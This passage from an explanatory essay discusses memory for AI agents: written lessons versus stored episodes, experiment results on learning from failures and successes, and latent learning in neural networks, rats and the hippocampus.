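On eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their sources. On tasks that it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the sources as well. Some of these failures have nothing to do with memory, since the agent failed 9.7% of the time when run again without it.

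These results suggest that written lessons aren't harmful in themselves. WikiTrace never edits a lesson or merges it with others, so it avoids the steps that did the most damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The agent opened the sources more often for hard tasks (44% of attempts) than for easy ones (22%). The whole system cost 17% more per task than using the lessons alone.

### Lessons from failure and from success

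An attempt can contain both good steps and mistakes, whether or not it succeeds. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5.5 wrote separate lessons about what had worked and what had not within each attempt. The agent had to search hundreds of tools for the right ones, then call them with the right arguments. Each row of the table covers 720 tasks.

| Lessons in context | Required tools found | Relevant calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
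|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| From failures | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| From successes | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| From both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Lessons from failures helped the agent find more of the tools it needed, while lessons from successes reduced wasted calls. Both kinds made the final answers more accurate, but the differences between the three sets of lessons were small enough to be due to chance.

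This agent searched more widely with stored lessons, whereas a burned cat usually does less afterwards. The difference may come from the instructions for writing the lessons, which called for constructive advice and not just a warning. In one task, the agent without lessons made a single vague search for three needs and found a tool for only one. With lessons from both successes and failures, it made three separate searches and found a tool for each need.

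The agent in this experiment did rewrite its lessons after every 20 tasks, and it still benefited from them. But it had made only nine updates before the last 20 tasks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the notes were most useful after about 20 updates and then got worse, so a longer run might have had a different result.

Lee and colleagues also compared the two sources of lessons, but they sorted whole attempts rather than parts of them. On two sets of tasks, lessons from failed attempts raised scores more than lessons from successful ones, and using both raised them most. With lessons from failures alone, however, the agent also failed most often on tasks it usually solved without memory, at just over 9% of them. Access to the original records reduced this to 7.1% in one set of tasks and 8.9% in the other. A failed attempt can teach the agent a lot, but its cause is easier to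 misjudge.

### Keeping the episode and choosing the lesson later

A cat that remembers the burn, and not just the rule "avoid lids", also remembers that the fire was lit. That fact may not be useful until she comes across a cold lid.

Rats can similarly use information that had no value to them when they got it. In experiments that Hugh Blodgett began in 1929 and Edward Tolman later developed, rats explored mazes containing food or water when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored both. When the experimenters returned them to the mazes hungry or thirsty, they hurried to the right place. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

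Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that neural networks are poor at latent learning when they have to rely on their weights. In one test, they trained a network on the definitions of many codes, each of which replaced 40 symbols with others, and on examples of encoded messages. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. After training, the network could encode those symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it almost always failed, even though it could recite the definition.

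The same happened with reversed facts. The network learned thousands of relations between invented things, along with most of their reversals, but it could not supply the reversals the researchers left out. Similarly, the fine-tuned model described earlier could not name invented celebrities from their descriptions.

The researchers then gave the network a form of episodic memory. For each question, they put at least one relevant training example into its context, usually with some irrelevant ones. The network did very well on both tests. Irrelevant examples alone made little difference, so the improvement didn't come just from having more text.

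A third test was closer to Tolman's. A simulated agent learned to find 15 objects in each of several mazes, and often passed five others that were never its goal. When the researchers later sent it to one of those five, it did better if it had records of earlier trips through the maze. But it was still much worse at finding these five than the 15 it had practised on. Planning a new route from an old trip takes many correct steps, while reversing a fact takes only one.

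A record is useful only if the network has learned to use it. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that contained both a fact and its reversal, the network got about 12% of the new reversals right, even with the relevant fact in its context. In the corresponding test with codes, it got about 6% right.

In animals, the hippocampus may help with learning from a single event. It quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex builds up general knowledge more slowly. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others, so latent learning probably doesn't always depend on the hippocampus.

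Storing episodes creates problems that these tests mostly avoid. Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant example themselves, whereas a real agent has to find it among everything it has stored. Its records also accumulate, so Zhang and colleagues think agents will eventually need a way to summarise them.

Records of failures may cause a further problem for small models, since they contain the text that Gumaan found such models tend to copy. Zhang and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on this, because most of their records came from successful attempts or correct solutions. An agent could store the full record of a failure and put only a description of it in the context, unless the model needs its exact text.

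To find the right episode, an agent also needs a measure of similarity, which is itself an inductive bias. If it searches its records for shared words, it will retrieve the same episode for every request containing "reschedule", just as the broad lesson applied to all of them. But unlike the lesson, the episode lets the agent compare the original request with the new one, and it may notice that this user wants a second meeting.
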